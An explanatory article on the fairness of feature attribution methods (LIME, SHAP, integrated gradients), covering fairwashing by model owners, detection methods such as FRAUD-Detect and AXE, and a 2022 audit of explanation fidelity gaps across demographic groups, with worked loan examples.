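# Fairness of feature attribution methods: fairwashing, procedural bias and gaps in explanation quality

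## What feature attributions are and three ways they can be unfair

Feature attribution methods explain individual predictions of machine-learning models. For a given prediction, such as a loan refusal, a method gives each input feature (income, debt, age and so on) a score for how much it raised or lowered the prediction. Developers use these scores to find faults in a model. Auditors, doctors and loan applicants may use them to judge whether a decision was made on acceptable grounds. Research on the fairness of these methods most often covers LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, which date from 2016 and 2017.

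The model being explained is usually a black box, because its owner keeps it secret or it has too many parameters for anyone to read. People therefore mostly have to trust the scores, which can be unfair in three ways. The scores can hide a model's bias against a group, show that the model's decision process differs for similar people from different groups, or be less accurate for one group than for another.

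### One loan applicant

Take an invented bank whose model gives each applicant a score and approves those at 0.5 or above. One applicant earns 40,000 dollars a year, owes 35,000 and has held the same job for 10 years. The model returns 0.27 and the bank refuses the loan. The average score among the bank's applicants is 0.40, so this applicant falls short of the average by 0.13. An attribution divides that shortfall among the features:

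| Feature | This applicant | Average applicant | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 40 | 50 | −0.08 |
| Debt (thousands) | 35 | 20 | −0.15 |
| Years in job | 10 | 5 | +0.10 |
| Total | | | −0.13 |

Debt hurt the applicant most, and their long time in one job helped. The arithmetic is easy to check because the model is a plain sum: 0.10 + 0.008 × income − 0.010 × debt + 0.020 × years. The applicant owes 15 thousand more than average, and each thousand lowers the output by 0.010, so debt contributes −0.15. The formula of a real black box is hidden, so an attribution method has to probe the model with other inputs, many of them artificial. Many of the problems discussed later start with the source of those inputs.

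### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations. It rests on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. Here the features are the players and the prediction is the winnings. Write F for the set of all features, S for any subset that leaves out feature i, and v(S) for the prediction to expect when only the features in S are known. The score of feature i is then

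$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in brackets is the change in the expected prediction when feature i becomes known. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. The score is therefore the average change over every order in which one could learn the applicant's features. For a linear model with independent features, the order makes no difference, and the formula reduces to the feature's weight times its distance from the mean. The table above uses this simpler formula.

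Whatever the model, the scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They proved that only Shapley values satisfy it along with two other conditions: a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

The difficult part is v(S), because most models cannot accept missing values. To find the expected prediction for someone when only their debt is known, the software must fill in an income and a job history. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of doing this. The interventional method draws the missing values from the whole dataset and ignores how they relate to the known ones, so it can produce people who could not exist, such as a 22-year-old with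 30 years in the same job. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023), which calls this method "marginal", points out that the model was not trained on such inputs. Research on fairwashing shows that a dishonest model owner can exploit this.

The observational approach draws only values that plausibly accompany the known ones, but it can credit features the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The observational scores still gave weight to body mass index, which the model had never received, because it correlates with the other features. An auditor might welcome this, since it could expose a model that reaches sex or race through correlated features, but a refused applicant would not. On real loan data, the same team set each applicant's top-ranked features to their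 averages one by one. The predicted risk of default fell far more when they used the interventional ranking than when they used the observational one.

### LIME

LIME stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to build a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the black box near one case. The software generates thousands of altered versions of the applicant and collects the black box's prediction for each. It then gives more weight to those close to the original and fits a linear model to the results. The coefficients of that linear model are the attribution. Formally, LIME picks the surrogate g that solves

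$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

Here f is the black box, z an altered input and z′ its simplified version in ones and zeros. The weight π shrinks with distance D from the applicant, as exp(−D²/σ²), and Ω penalises complexity, for instance by capping the number of features. The method assumes the black box is close to linear around the applicant. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if it is highly non-linear even there, a faithful explanation of this kind may not exist.

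For text, LIME masks or replaces words, and for images it masks patches of similar pixels, as *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) describes. It handles tables of personal data differently, and *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) reconstructs the procedure from the public software. By default, LIME divides each feature's range into four bins holding equal shares of the training data. To create an artificial person, it picks a random bin for each feature and draws a value from a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges. Because it draws each feature separately, LIME can also produce combinations that no real person has. The surrogate's only inputs are whether each value falls in the same bin as the applicant's.

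The bins change what a score means. Suppose the artificial debts in the four bins average 5, 13, 21 and 41 thousand dollars, and our applicant is in the top bin. With many samples and no penalty term, LIME compares the top bin's average of 41 with the other three bins' average of 13, so its score for debt is −0.010 × (41 − 13), or −0.28. SHAP gave −0.15 for the same debt in the same model. The scores differ because the two methods compare the applicant with different people, so neither is a mistake.

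Garreau and von Luxburg also proved that LIME's scores on a linear model are proportional to the true coefficients, and that features the model ignores get a score of zero, apart from sampling noise. But they showed that LIME can produce misleading artefacts on models that split the data into boxes, as decision trees do, and that some settings of the neighbourhood width make a feature's score vanish. Two applicants in the same bins get essentially the same explanation, but a small change that moves an applicant into a different bin can change the explanation completely.

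### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed a method for neural networks that needs the model's gradients, the rates at which the prediction changes as each feature changes. The user first chooses a baseline x′, a reference input. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input x, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies it by the distance covered:

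$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the prediction for the input minus the prediction for the baseline. The artificial inputs are points along the line from x′ to x, and 20 to 300 of them are usually enough. The method assumes that the model is differentiable almost everywhere and that the baseline is a reasonable way to represent the absence of information.

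The scores depend heavily on that second assumption. With the average applicant as the baseline, integrated gradients reproduces the table above. With a baseline of zero income, zero debt and zero years in work, the scores become +0.32, −0.35 and +0.20. Income now counts in the applicant's favour, though neither the model nor the applicant has changed. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) explains why the baseline matters by splitting each score into a gradient part and a distance part, which gives more weight to values far from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline where the prediction is near zero, such as a black image, but a loan form has no equally obvious candidate.

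Even with the same baseline, integrated gradients can differ from Shapley values when features interact. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). The first number is always the smaller along the straight line from baseline to input, so integrated gradients credits it with the whole output of 1. Shapley values average over both orders of changing the numbers, and whichever changes second produces the rise, so each number gets one half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

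### Groups, fidelity and faithfulness

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, that defines the groups under comparison. The commonest measure of unequal outcomes is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions:

$$DP = \bigl|P(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=s_1) - P(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=s_2)\bigr|$$

If a bank approves 60 of every 100 men and 45 of every 100 women, the gap in approval rates is 15 percentage points. Two related measures also account for whether applicants would repay. Equal opportunity compares approval rates only among people who would repay, while equalised odds compares them separately among those who would and those who would not.

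Two further terms describe how good an explanation is. Fidelity is the agreement between a surrogate's predictions and those of the black box, averaged over many cases. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measure fidelity this way in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*. Faithfulness is whether the features an attribution ranks highest are the ones that change the prediction. Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) test this in *Fairness via Explanation Quality* by keeping the top five features fixed, adding noise to the rest and recording how far the prediction shifts. A large shift means the ranking missed an important feature. They also call this "fidelity", which has caused some confusion.

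An explanation can have perfect fidelity and still rank the features wrongly. If we shuffle the loan applicant's scores so that income gets −0.15, debt +0.10 and years in job −0.08, the total is still −0.13 and the reconstructed prediction is still 0.27, so fidelity is perfect. But the ranking is wrong, because raising the applicant's income to the average would lift the prediction by only 0.08, while cutting the debt to the average would lift it by 0.15. A surrogate can also rank the features correctly but predict 0.55, an approval, where the model predicts 0.27.

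This is why two studies from the same year seem to contradict each other about SHAP. Balagopalan and colleagues found no difference in fidelity between groups when SHAP used every feature, because local accuracy guarantees perfect fidelity. Dai and colleagues tested the rankings and found significant differences between groups more often with SHAP than with any of the five other methods they tried.

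### Three separate questions

An explanation can be unfair by making a biased model look fair. Presenting such an explanation is called fairwashing. Suppose a bank's model takes 0.20 off every woman's score, and the bank explains its refusals with a surrogate model that leaves sex out. Each woman it refuses reads that her debts were too high.

A model can be unfair by using different reasons for similar people in different groups. Suppose a man and a woman with identical finances both score 0.60 and get the loan. Relative to the average score of 0.40, his attributions are +0.25 for income, −0.10 for debt and +0.05 for years in job. Hers are +0.15, −0.15 and +0.20. The demographic parity gap cannot detect this difference because the outcomes match. But her income raises her score less than his does, and her debt lowers it more. This would matter if she changed jobs, because more of her score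 comes from years in job. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of over 300 publications, uses a similar pair of applicants to illustrate what it calls procedural bias.

Explanations can be less accurate for some groups than for others. Suppose a surrogate agrees with the bank's model on 95 of every 100 men but only 80 of every 100 women. The model itself may be fair, but its explanations are less accurate for women. Dai and colleagues describe how such a gap could harm patients in a hospital. In their example, a diagnostic model wrongly relies on the hospital's name and the patient's postcode. The explanations for men reveal this, so doctors rightly overrule the model. The explanations for women list fever and heart rate instead, so doctors trust the model and misdiagnose more women.

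Dai and colleagues distinguish the portrayal of a model's fairness from equal performance across groups. *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the fairness of a model's decision process from the quality of its explanations. These distinctions are harder to make in practice. When a man and a woman with the same finances get different attribution scores, a reader cannot tell from the scores alone whether the model is treating them differently or the method is describing one of them badly.

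### The datasets

Most of the experiments use a few public datasets. The details below come mainly from *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). The size of German Credit comes from *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2019), the origin of the law school data from *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021), and the remaining figures from Balagopalan and colleagues.

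| Dataset | People | Outcome to predict | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 respondents to a US census survey, 1994 | Income above 50,000 dollars | Results depend heavily on the arbitrary threshold |
| COMPAS | Defendants in Broward County, Florida, 2013–2014 | Reoffending within two years | Labels record arrests, not offences |
| German Credit | 1,000 borrowers from a bank in southern Germany, 1973–1975 | Repayment on time | Nobody can recover the borrowers' sex |
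| LSAC | Students at 163 US law schools, 1991 | Passing the bar exam | About 95% pass |
| MIMIC | 21,139 intensive-care patients | Death in intensive care | About 88% survive |

The flaw in German Credit is the most damaging for this subject. One code in the data covers married, separated or divorced women as well as single men, but the original documentation described every code as belonging to one sex only. Many fairness studies have relied on that documentation to split the borrowers into men and women, and *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* calls such experiments "noisy at best". The same objection applies to Dai and colleagues' comparison of men and women in German Credit. COMPAS has a subtler problem. If police arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct, a model can look fair when judged against the recorded labels and still be unfair to the people those labels describe.

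## Fairwashing: explanations that hide a model's bias

*Fairwashing* (2019) introduced the term fairwashing for explanations that make a biased model look fair. It treats the practice as a form of rationalisation, in which a company makes a decision with an unfair model and afterwards gives a respectable reason for it. A refused applicant who receives such a reason loses the chance to contest the decision.

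Both surrogates and feature attributions can mislead in this way. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2021) found surrogates that showed less than half of a model's unfairness while agreeing with over 92% of its decisions on Adult and over 81% on COMPAS. Popoola and Sheppard describe a 2020 attack in which LIME and SHAP gave fair-looking explanations of a model that discriminated in use. Detecting fairwashing is harder, and the 2019 paper left it to future work.

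### Why high fidelity proves little

Fairwashed surrogates can agree with the model often enough to pass an auditor's fidelity check. Aïvodji and colleagues tried two versions of this check. First they tested the surrogates on people whose data had not been used to build them. Fidelity and apparent fairness hardly changed, so most of the manipulated explanations would have gone unnoticed. Then they replaced the model with a different one, as happens when a company updates its software. On Adult, a surrogate that agreed with 95% of a neural network's decisions also agreed with 93% to 95% of the decisions of three other models.

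The check fails because many surrogates can imitate a model about equally well, and some look much fairer than others. Aïvodji and colleagues proposed measuring the opportunity for fairwashing by setting a minimum fidelity and computing the range of demographic parity gaps among the surrogates that reach it. If the range stretches from the model's own gap down to zero, the company can pick whichever surrogate suits it. The range was wider on Adult than on COMPAS. An auditor can use the range to judge how easily a company could cheat, but not to determine whether it did.

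### Fairness preservation

A more direct requirement is that the explanation should look as unfair as the model is. Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2021), in *What will it take to generate fairness-preserving explanations?*, put this as a formula. Let f be the model, g the surrogate, M a measure of group fairness and τ a small tolerance. The explanation preserves fairness if

$$|M(f) - M(g)| \le \tau$$

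M is usually the demographic parity gap, because the other common measures also require knowing who would have repaid. Local methods such as LIME raise a further difficulty because they fit a new surrogate for every person. Balagopalan and colleagues therefore record each surrogate's prediction only for the person it was fitted to.

They also proved a theorem that identifies which errors matter. Define the signed error for a person x as the surrogate's output minus the model's:

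$$e(x) = g(x) - f(x)$$

If 1 means approval and 0 means refusal, the error is +1 when the surrogate approves someone the model refused, −1 when it refuses someone the model approved, and 0 when they agree. Averaging over everyone in group A, and then over everyone in group B, gives

$$\bar g_A = \bar f_A + \bar e_A, \qquad \bar g_B = \bar f_B + \bar e_B$$

The bars stand for group averages, so the first two terms in each equation are simply approval rates. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

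$$(\bar g_A - \bar g_B) - (\bar f_A - \bar f_B) = \bar e_A - \bar e_B$$

The surrogate's demographic parity gap minus the model's therefore equals the difference between the groups' mean signed errors. The gaps here are signed, unlike in the earlier definition, to distinguish a bias against A from a bias against B.

Balagopalan and colleagues present the theorem for surrogates that imitate the model closely, but the algebra holds for any surrogate. Their experiment found a correlation of exactly 1 between the two sides of the equation, as expected from the algebra.

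### A lender with two thresholds

Suppose a lender has ten applicants in each of two groups, one at each whole-number income from 1 to 10. It requires an income of at least 5 in group A and at least 7 in group B, so it approves six people in A and four in B, a gap of 20 percentage points in approval rates. The lender explains its decisions with a surrogate model that applies a single threshold of 6 to everybody.

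| | Group A | Group B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's approval rate | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Surrogate's approval rate | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Agreement with the lender | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Mean signed error | −0.10 | +0.10 | −0.20 |

The surrogate is wrong about one person in each group. In A it refuses the applicant with an income of 5, whom the lender approved. In B it approves the applicant with an income of 6, whom the lender refused. Fidelity is 90% overall and in each group, so neither the average nor a comparison of groups reveals the problem. Only the signed errors do. They differ by −0.20 between the groups, which is exactly the amount of the lender's bias that is missing from the surrogate.

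An explanation can hide a model's bias even when nobody intends it to. Dai and colleagues describe a similar model with a threshold of 6 for one group and 5 for the other. When the groups are the same size, a method that optimizes overall fit will place the threshold near 5.5, which is wrong for both. When they made the first group 27% of the population, LIME's boundary moved close to 5, the majority's threshold.

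That second case is easier to detect. If our lender's surrogate used group A's threshold of 5 for everyone, it would agree with every decision in A but only 80% of those in B. Comparing fidelity between groups, as Balagopalan and colleagues did in the same paper, would reveal this gap. The comparison would not reveal errors that are equally common in both groups but run in opposite directions.

### Comparing the errors of each group

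Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, turned the pattern of errors into a detector called FRAUD-Detect, which they describe as the first method for detecting fairwashing. It begins with a set of people who have complained about their decisions. The auditor has their data and the decisions they received, and requires the company to supply a surrogate. The auditor then calculates two rates for each group:

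- T, the share of the people approved by the model whom the surrogate also approves
- F, the share of the people refused by the model whom the surrogate approves

Together with 1 − T and 1 − F, this makes four numbers per group. The auditor compares the two sets using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

$$D = \sum_{r} r_A \log \frac{r_A}{r_B}$$

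The sum runs over the four rates. If D exceeds a chosen threshold, the auditor treats the surrogate as fairwashed. In the lender example, T is 5/6 for group A and 1 for group B, while F is 0 for A and 1/6 for B. The rates clearly differ, although agreement is the same in both groups. (D itself is infinite here, because with so few people some rates are zero.)

Shamsabadi and colleagues point out that surrogates built without intent to deceive also understate bias, so a simpler test that compares the surrogate's demographic parity gap with the model's could mistake them for fairwashing. When T and F are the same for both groups, the surrogate's gap is the model's gap multiplied by T − F. With T at 0.9 and F at 0.1, a gap of 20 points shrinks to 16. The threshold for D has to separate this accidental shrinkage from deliberate shrinkage.

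They tested the detector on COMPAS, Adult and Bank Marketing, a dataset about the customers of a Portuguese bank. On COMPAS, D quadrupled when the apparent gap of decision trees explaining a random forest was halved. They also considered a company that knows about the test and designs its surrogate to pass. With a threshold of 0.2, the company could hide a 21-point gap completely. With a threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap it could show was about 11 points.

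Shamsabadi and colleagues take this as evidence that the detector is robust, though the company in the second case still hid half of its bias. The stricter threshold would also cause false alarms. On COMPAS, surrogates with only mild fairwashing had average divergences between 0.10 and 0.17. On Bank Marketing, the measure barely changed with the degree of fairwashing. For one pairing of model and surrogate, D averaged 0.035 under mild fairwashing and 0.034 under strong fairwashing. An auditor would need a separate threshold for each dataset, and some datasets may not have a useful one.

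Shamsabadi and colleagues conclude that a surrogate of a biased model always understates the bias unless it has perfect fidelity, but the signed-error theorem allows an exception. Suppose another surrogate wrongly approves one applicant and wrongly refuses one in each of the lender's groups. The errors cancel, so the surrogate shows the full gap of 20 points. Yet its rates of wrong approval and wrong refusal differ between the groups, because the lender approved six people in A and only four in B, and D comes to about 0.04. A low divergence and an accurate picture of the model's bias are therefore different things. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) similarly warns, in its summary of detection work, that large differences in fidelity between groups can suggest fairwashing, but that any imperfect surrogate will produce some differences.

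### Testing the ranking of features

All of these methods compare the surrogate's predictions with the model's. This doesn't help with SHAP, because its scores always add up to the model's prediction. Every signed error is therefore zero, and the demographic parity gap is unchanged. A manipulated explanation can still attribute an effect of the applicant's sex to debt. An auditor has to test the ranking of the features to detect this.

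In January 2026, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues reported such a test in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*. They replicated the 2020 attack on German Credit, COMPAS and Communities and Crime, another criminal justice dataset. Their ten manipulated models decided by sex alone on German Credit and by race alone on the other two datasets, but led LIME or SHAP to name one or two irrelevant features, called foils. They then wrote competing explanations by hand, which named the protected attribute, a foil or another feature as the most important. A good quality metric should give the highest score to the explanations that name the protected attribute.

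Two of the metrics they tried measure prediction gaps. PGI adds noise to the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the model's output changes, with a larger change indicating a better explanation. PGU adds noise to the lowest-ranked features, so a smaller change is better. The faithfulness test described earlier is of the second type.

The third metric is AXE, which the same group introduced a year earlier (Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*). It measures whether the top-ranked features are enough to predict what the model decided. For each person, the procedure is as follows:

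1. Take the n features that the explanation ranks highest. The fairwashing test used only one.
2. Find the k real people in the dataset who are most similar to this person on those features, ignoring all others.
3. Predict the model's decision for this person from its decisions for those neighbours.
4. Check whether the prediction is right.

The AXE score is the share of people for whom AXE correctly predicts the model's decision. For example, a model might approve all men and refuse all women. If the explanation attributes a woman's refusal to her sex, her neighbours are all women, whom the model also refused, so AXE correctly predicts her refusal. If the explanation attributes it to debt, her neighbours are men and women with similar debts. The model approved about half of them, so AXE's prediction is right only about half the time.

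The table gives the range of scores across the ten manipulated models. PGU is reversed so that higher is better for all three metrics. A metric fails on a model if it does not score the true explanation above every foil.

| Metric | True explanation | Foils | Failures out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AXE | 0.955 to 1.000 | 0.680 to 0.765 | 0 |
| PGI | 0.005 to 0.103 | 0 to 0.148 | 3 |
| PGU | −0.534 to −0.091 | −0.536 to −0.077 | 7 |

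Even this count overstates how well the prediction-gap metrics perform, because it leaves out explanations that named some other feature. On one COMPAS model, PGI passed by scoring the true explanation at 0.006 and the foil at 0, but it gave the other explanations an average of 0.067. If the true explanation must also score better than those, PGI fails on six of the ten models and PGU on eight, while AXE still passes on all ten.

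The prediction-gap metrics failed because they rely on the same kind of artificial inputs as LIME and SHAP. The manipulated models discriminate when given real people's data but behave differently on artificial inputs, so both the explanations and the metrics can miss the discrimination. Rawal and colleagues showed in 2025 that if a metric rewards explanations for predicting the model's output on randomly perturbed inputs, and uses squared error, LIME's explanation gets the best possible score. PGI differs from such a metric mainly in using absolute error. AXE avoids the problem because it uses only real people's data and the model's decisions about them.

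Prediction-gap metrics can also fail to distinguish correct from incorrect explanations when there is no attack. In a small artificial example with two features, only one of which affected the model, both possible explanations had a PGI score of zero until the noise was large enough to push inputs across the decision boundary. By then, many of the perturbed inputs no longer resembled the data.

AXE's perfect record comes from an easy test. Each model relied on a single feature, so the true explanation could predict almost every decision. A real lender is more likely to combine sex with income and debt, which would reduce the true explanation's advantage. AXE also gives high scores to features that predict the decision whether or not the model uses them. If most part-time workers in the data are women, an explanation that names working hours will score well even if the model discriminates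 by sex. The flaw in German Credit's sex column matters little here because the models were designed to discriminate on that column, whatever it records.

### Measuring outcomes directly

An auditor who can run real people's data through the model should first compare approval rates between groups, which requires no explanations and may make them unnecessary. In the AXE experiments, the models decided by race or sex alone, so this comparison would have revealed a gap of nearly 100 percentage points. FRAUD-Detect requires the auditor to know each complainant's group and decision, which is already enough to calculate the model's gap among complainants, though they may not be typical of all applicants. Popoola and Sheppard report a proof that fairwashing remains possible even when a model's predictions are public, if the auditor relies on explanations instead.

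A rejected applicant sees only one decision and one explanation, and Dai and colleagues note that people who use explanations may lack the data to measure fairness. Regulators have better access, but often through an interface that the company runs. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) point out in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that a company could show regulators a fair model through that interface while using a discriminatory one on the public. They prove that an auditor with no other source of information cannot detect this.

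Their remedy is to compare the audit interface with what ordinary users see. The public site may not record sex, so the auditor estimates it from first names and calculates how many mismatches the estimates would cause if the company were honest. More mismatches than that suggest manipulation. They simulated this on Adult with a model that gave women favourable predictions at 24% of the rate for men, far below the 80% that a common US guideline requires. Changing 32% of women's unfavourable results on the audit interface was enough to make the model look compliant. With name-based estimates that were 94.2% accurate, cross-checking 127 out of 750 queries detected the manipulation 70% of the time. The method fails if the company supplies the accuracy figure for the estimates, or if it recognises the auditor on the public site and responds differently.

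Measuring outcomes reliably does not show what caused them. A 20-point gap in approval rates could come from separate thresholds, from a feature that correlates with group membership or from real differences in debt, and each needs a different remedy. Two groups can also have equal approval rates for different reasons, just as the man and woman in the earlier example both scored 0.60 for different reasons.

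An auditor can test whether a model uses sex directly by submitting pairs of applicants who differ only in sex and comparing the decisions. If the decision changes for 1% of pairs, the auditor needs about 300 random pairs for a 95% chance of finding such a pair. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) showed that counterfactual explanations, which give the nearest input that would have received the opposite decision, can greatly reduce the number of queries. For a linear model, the counterfactual changes each feature in proportion to its weight. The auditor therefore needs only one query, because the counterfactual leaves sex unchanged only if its weight is zero.

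How many queries an explanation saves the auditor depends on its type. Yadav and colleagues also examined anchors, which describe a region of inputs where the decision stays the same. In the worst case, anchors gave the auditor no information beyond the predictions, but in experiments they usually reduced the number of queries.

These guarantees assume that the company answers truthfully, but an auditor looking for fairwashing cannot assume that. An auditor with query access can partly check the company's answer by submitting the counterfactual as a new applicant and seeing whether the decision changes. If the decision stays the same, the explanation is false. Even if it changes, the company may have passed over a closer counterfactual in which only the applicant's sex was different.

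## The 2022 audit of surrogate accuracy across groups in four datasets

A surrogate can imitate a model less accurately for one group than for another even when nobody intends to deceive. Balagopalan and colleagues looked for such gaps in four datasets, using two kinds of black-box model and four explanation methods. Most of the gaps were small, but a few were very large. The largest are too big to be chance, although the paper's significance test cannot show this. Many of the smaller ones may be noise.

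### How the audit worked

The datasets were Adult, LSAC, MIMIC and a set of 6,150 defendants from the COMPAS data. The audit compared the sexes in Adult and MIMIC, two racial groups among the COMPAS defendants and five racial groups in LSAC. For each dataset, the team trained two black boxes: a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability, and a neural network with one hidden layer. They withheld the protected attribute from the black boxes and the surrogates.

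The researchers split each dataset at random, using 50% of the people to train the black box, 30% to train the surrogates, 10% to choose the surrogates' settings and 10% for testing. They ran each experiment five times and averaged the results.

Two of the explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, are local. The other two each fit one global surrogate to the whole dataset. One uses a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, and the other uses a small decision tree, which makes predictions through a short series of yes-or-no questions.

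The team measured fidelity in three ways:

- Accuracy is the share of people for whom the surrogate and the black box make the same decision, with a cutoff of 0.5.
- AUROC is the chance that the surrogate gives a higher score to a random person whom the black box accepts than to a random person whom it rejects. It does not depend on the surrogate's cutoff.
- Mean error is the average signed error.

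### Two measures of the gap

Balagopalan and colleagues defined two fidelity gaps. The maximum gap from average is the overall fidelity minus that of the worst-served group. The mean gap between groups is the average difference over all pairs of groups. If L is the overall fidelity, L<sub>j</sub> the fidelity for group j and G the number of groups, then

$$\Delta_{\max} = \max_j\,(L - L_j), \qquad \Delta_{\text{mean}} = \frac{2}{G(G-1)}\sum_{j<k} |L_j - L_k|$$

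Suppose a surrogate imitates a bank's model for 1,000 applicants in three groups:

| Group | Applicants | Same decision as the model | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 760 | 95% |
| B | 150 | 135 | 90% |
| C | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| All | 1,000 | 930 | 93% |

The maximum gap is 93 − 70, or 23 percentage points. The three pairs differ by 5, 25 and 20 points, so the mean gap is 16.7. An auditor who saw only the overall 93% would miss the problem, because group C is 5% of the applicants.

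With only two groups, the maximum gap in accuracy equals the mean gap multiplied by the better-served group's share of the people. Dividing the maximum gap by the mean gap therefore gives that share, which identifies the group the surrogate serves worse even if a paper does not report it.

### What the surrogates got wrong

The table shows LIME's gaps in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Black box | Maximum gap from average | Mean gap between groups |
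|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Logistic regression | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Adult | Neural network | 6.9 | 20.6 |
| LSAC | Logistic regression | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| LSAC | Neural network | 21.4 | 12.2 |
| MIMIC | Logistic regression | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| MIMIC | Neural network | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism | Logistic regression | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Recidivism | Neural network | 0.9 | 2.4 |

The gaps are larger for the neural networks, probably because LIME's linear surrogates suit logistic regression better.

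On Adult, 6.9 divided by 20.6 is about one third, so the sex for which LIME was more accurate makes up about a third of the people. Men are about two thirds of Adult, so LIME was less accurate for men. A likely reason is that the neural network predicted a high income 16 percentage points more often for men than for women. A useless surrogate that always predicted "low income" would therefore match the network 16 points more often for women. Much of the 20.6-point gap may come from this difference in predictions.

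The other fidelity measures support this reading. LIME's gap between the sexes on Adult was only 3.0 points in AUROC and 0.8 points in mean error. The signed-error theorem therefore implies that the surrogates misstated the difference between men's and women's average scores by less than one point. The gap in accuracy can be large even when the explanations hide almost none of the model's bias.

The LSAC result depends partly on how the team trained the neural network. Few students fail the bar exam, so the team repeated the records of those who did until each outcome made up half of the training data. Without this step, LIME's mean gap for the neural network was 2.9 points instead of 12.2, but the gap for logistic regression rose from 1.5 to 4.6 points.

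The global surrogates also did worst on LSAC. When they imitated the neural network, the additive model scored 13.5 points below its overall average on the worst-served racial group, and the tree scored 11.5 points below. On the other three datasets, no global surrogate had a mean accuracy gap above 4.5 points. The tree that imitated MIMIC's logistic regression had an accuracy gap of only 1.2 points but an AUROC gap of 8.1. The regression predicted survival for 96% of patients, so a surrogate could match nearly all its predictions and still rank the patients of one sex badly.

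MIT News' *In bias we trust?* reported that explanations were often worse for minority groups, but the worst-served group varies, so an auditor has to check every group. Balagopalan and colleagues listed the worst-served group for 16 combinations of dataset, black-box model and global surrogate. It was the largest group in seven cases and the smallest in six. In the other three, all from LSAC, it was a middle-sized racial group. Popoola and Sheppard describe a 2023 study of image classifiers in which heat maps of the important pixels were less precise for men.

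### Why SHAP's gap is zero

SHAP had no fidelity gap on any dataset when it used all the features, because local accuracy guarantees that the attributions and the average score add up to each prediction. The guarantee fails when the explanation leaves features out. Suppose the average score is 0.40 and an applicant's attributions are +0.15 for income, −0.04 for debt and −0.03 for years in job. The total is 0.48, which is a refusal. If the explanation keeps only income, the total becomes 0.55, which is an approval. Such errors will be more common in a group whose decisions depend on many small contributions.

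Balagopalan and colleagues found that both SHAP and LIME had larger gaps when they used fewer features. Explanations for ordinary users usually list only a few features, so many users never see the version with a gap of zero.

### Fairer models and less revealing features

The largest fidelity gaps occurred on Adult and LSAC, and Balagopalan and colleagues suggested that these gaps were linked to the unfairness of the black-box models on those datasets. On the recidivism data, however, the neural network's demographic parity gap was 22 points, larger than on Adult, but LIME's accuracy gap was only 2.4 points. Unequal predictions seem to cause large fidelity gaps only when the surrogate also fits the model badly.

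The team tested the link by making two neural networks fairer. They used adversarial debiasing, which trains a second network to predict each person's group from the model's output and penalises the model when those predictions are correct. This cut the demographic parity gap from 14 to 9 points on LSAC and from 2 to 0.6 on MIMIC. The table gives the mean gaps between groups before and after debiasing.

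| Dataset | Surrogate | Accuracy gap | AUROC gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAC | Additive model | 7.3 → 1.5 | 5.2 → 1.4 |
| LSAC | Tree | 7.4 → 0.8 | 5.8 → 7.0 |
| MIMIC | Additive model | 2.2 → 1.0 | 1.8 → 0.6 |
| MIMIC | Tree | 2.0 → 1.6 | 3.0 → 4.1 |

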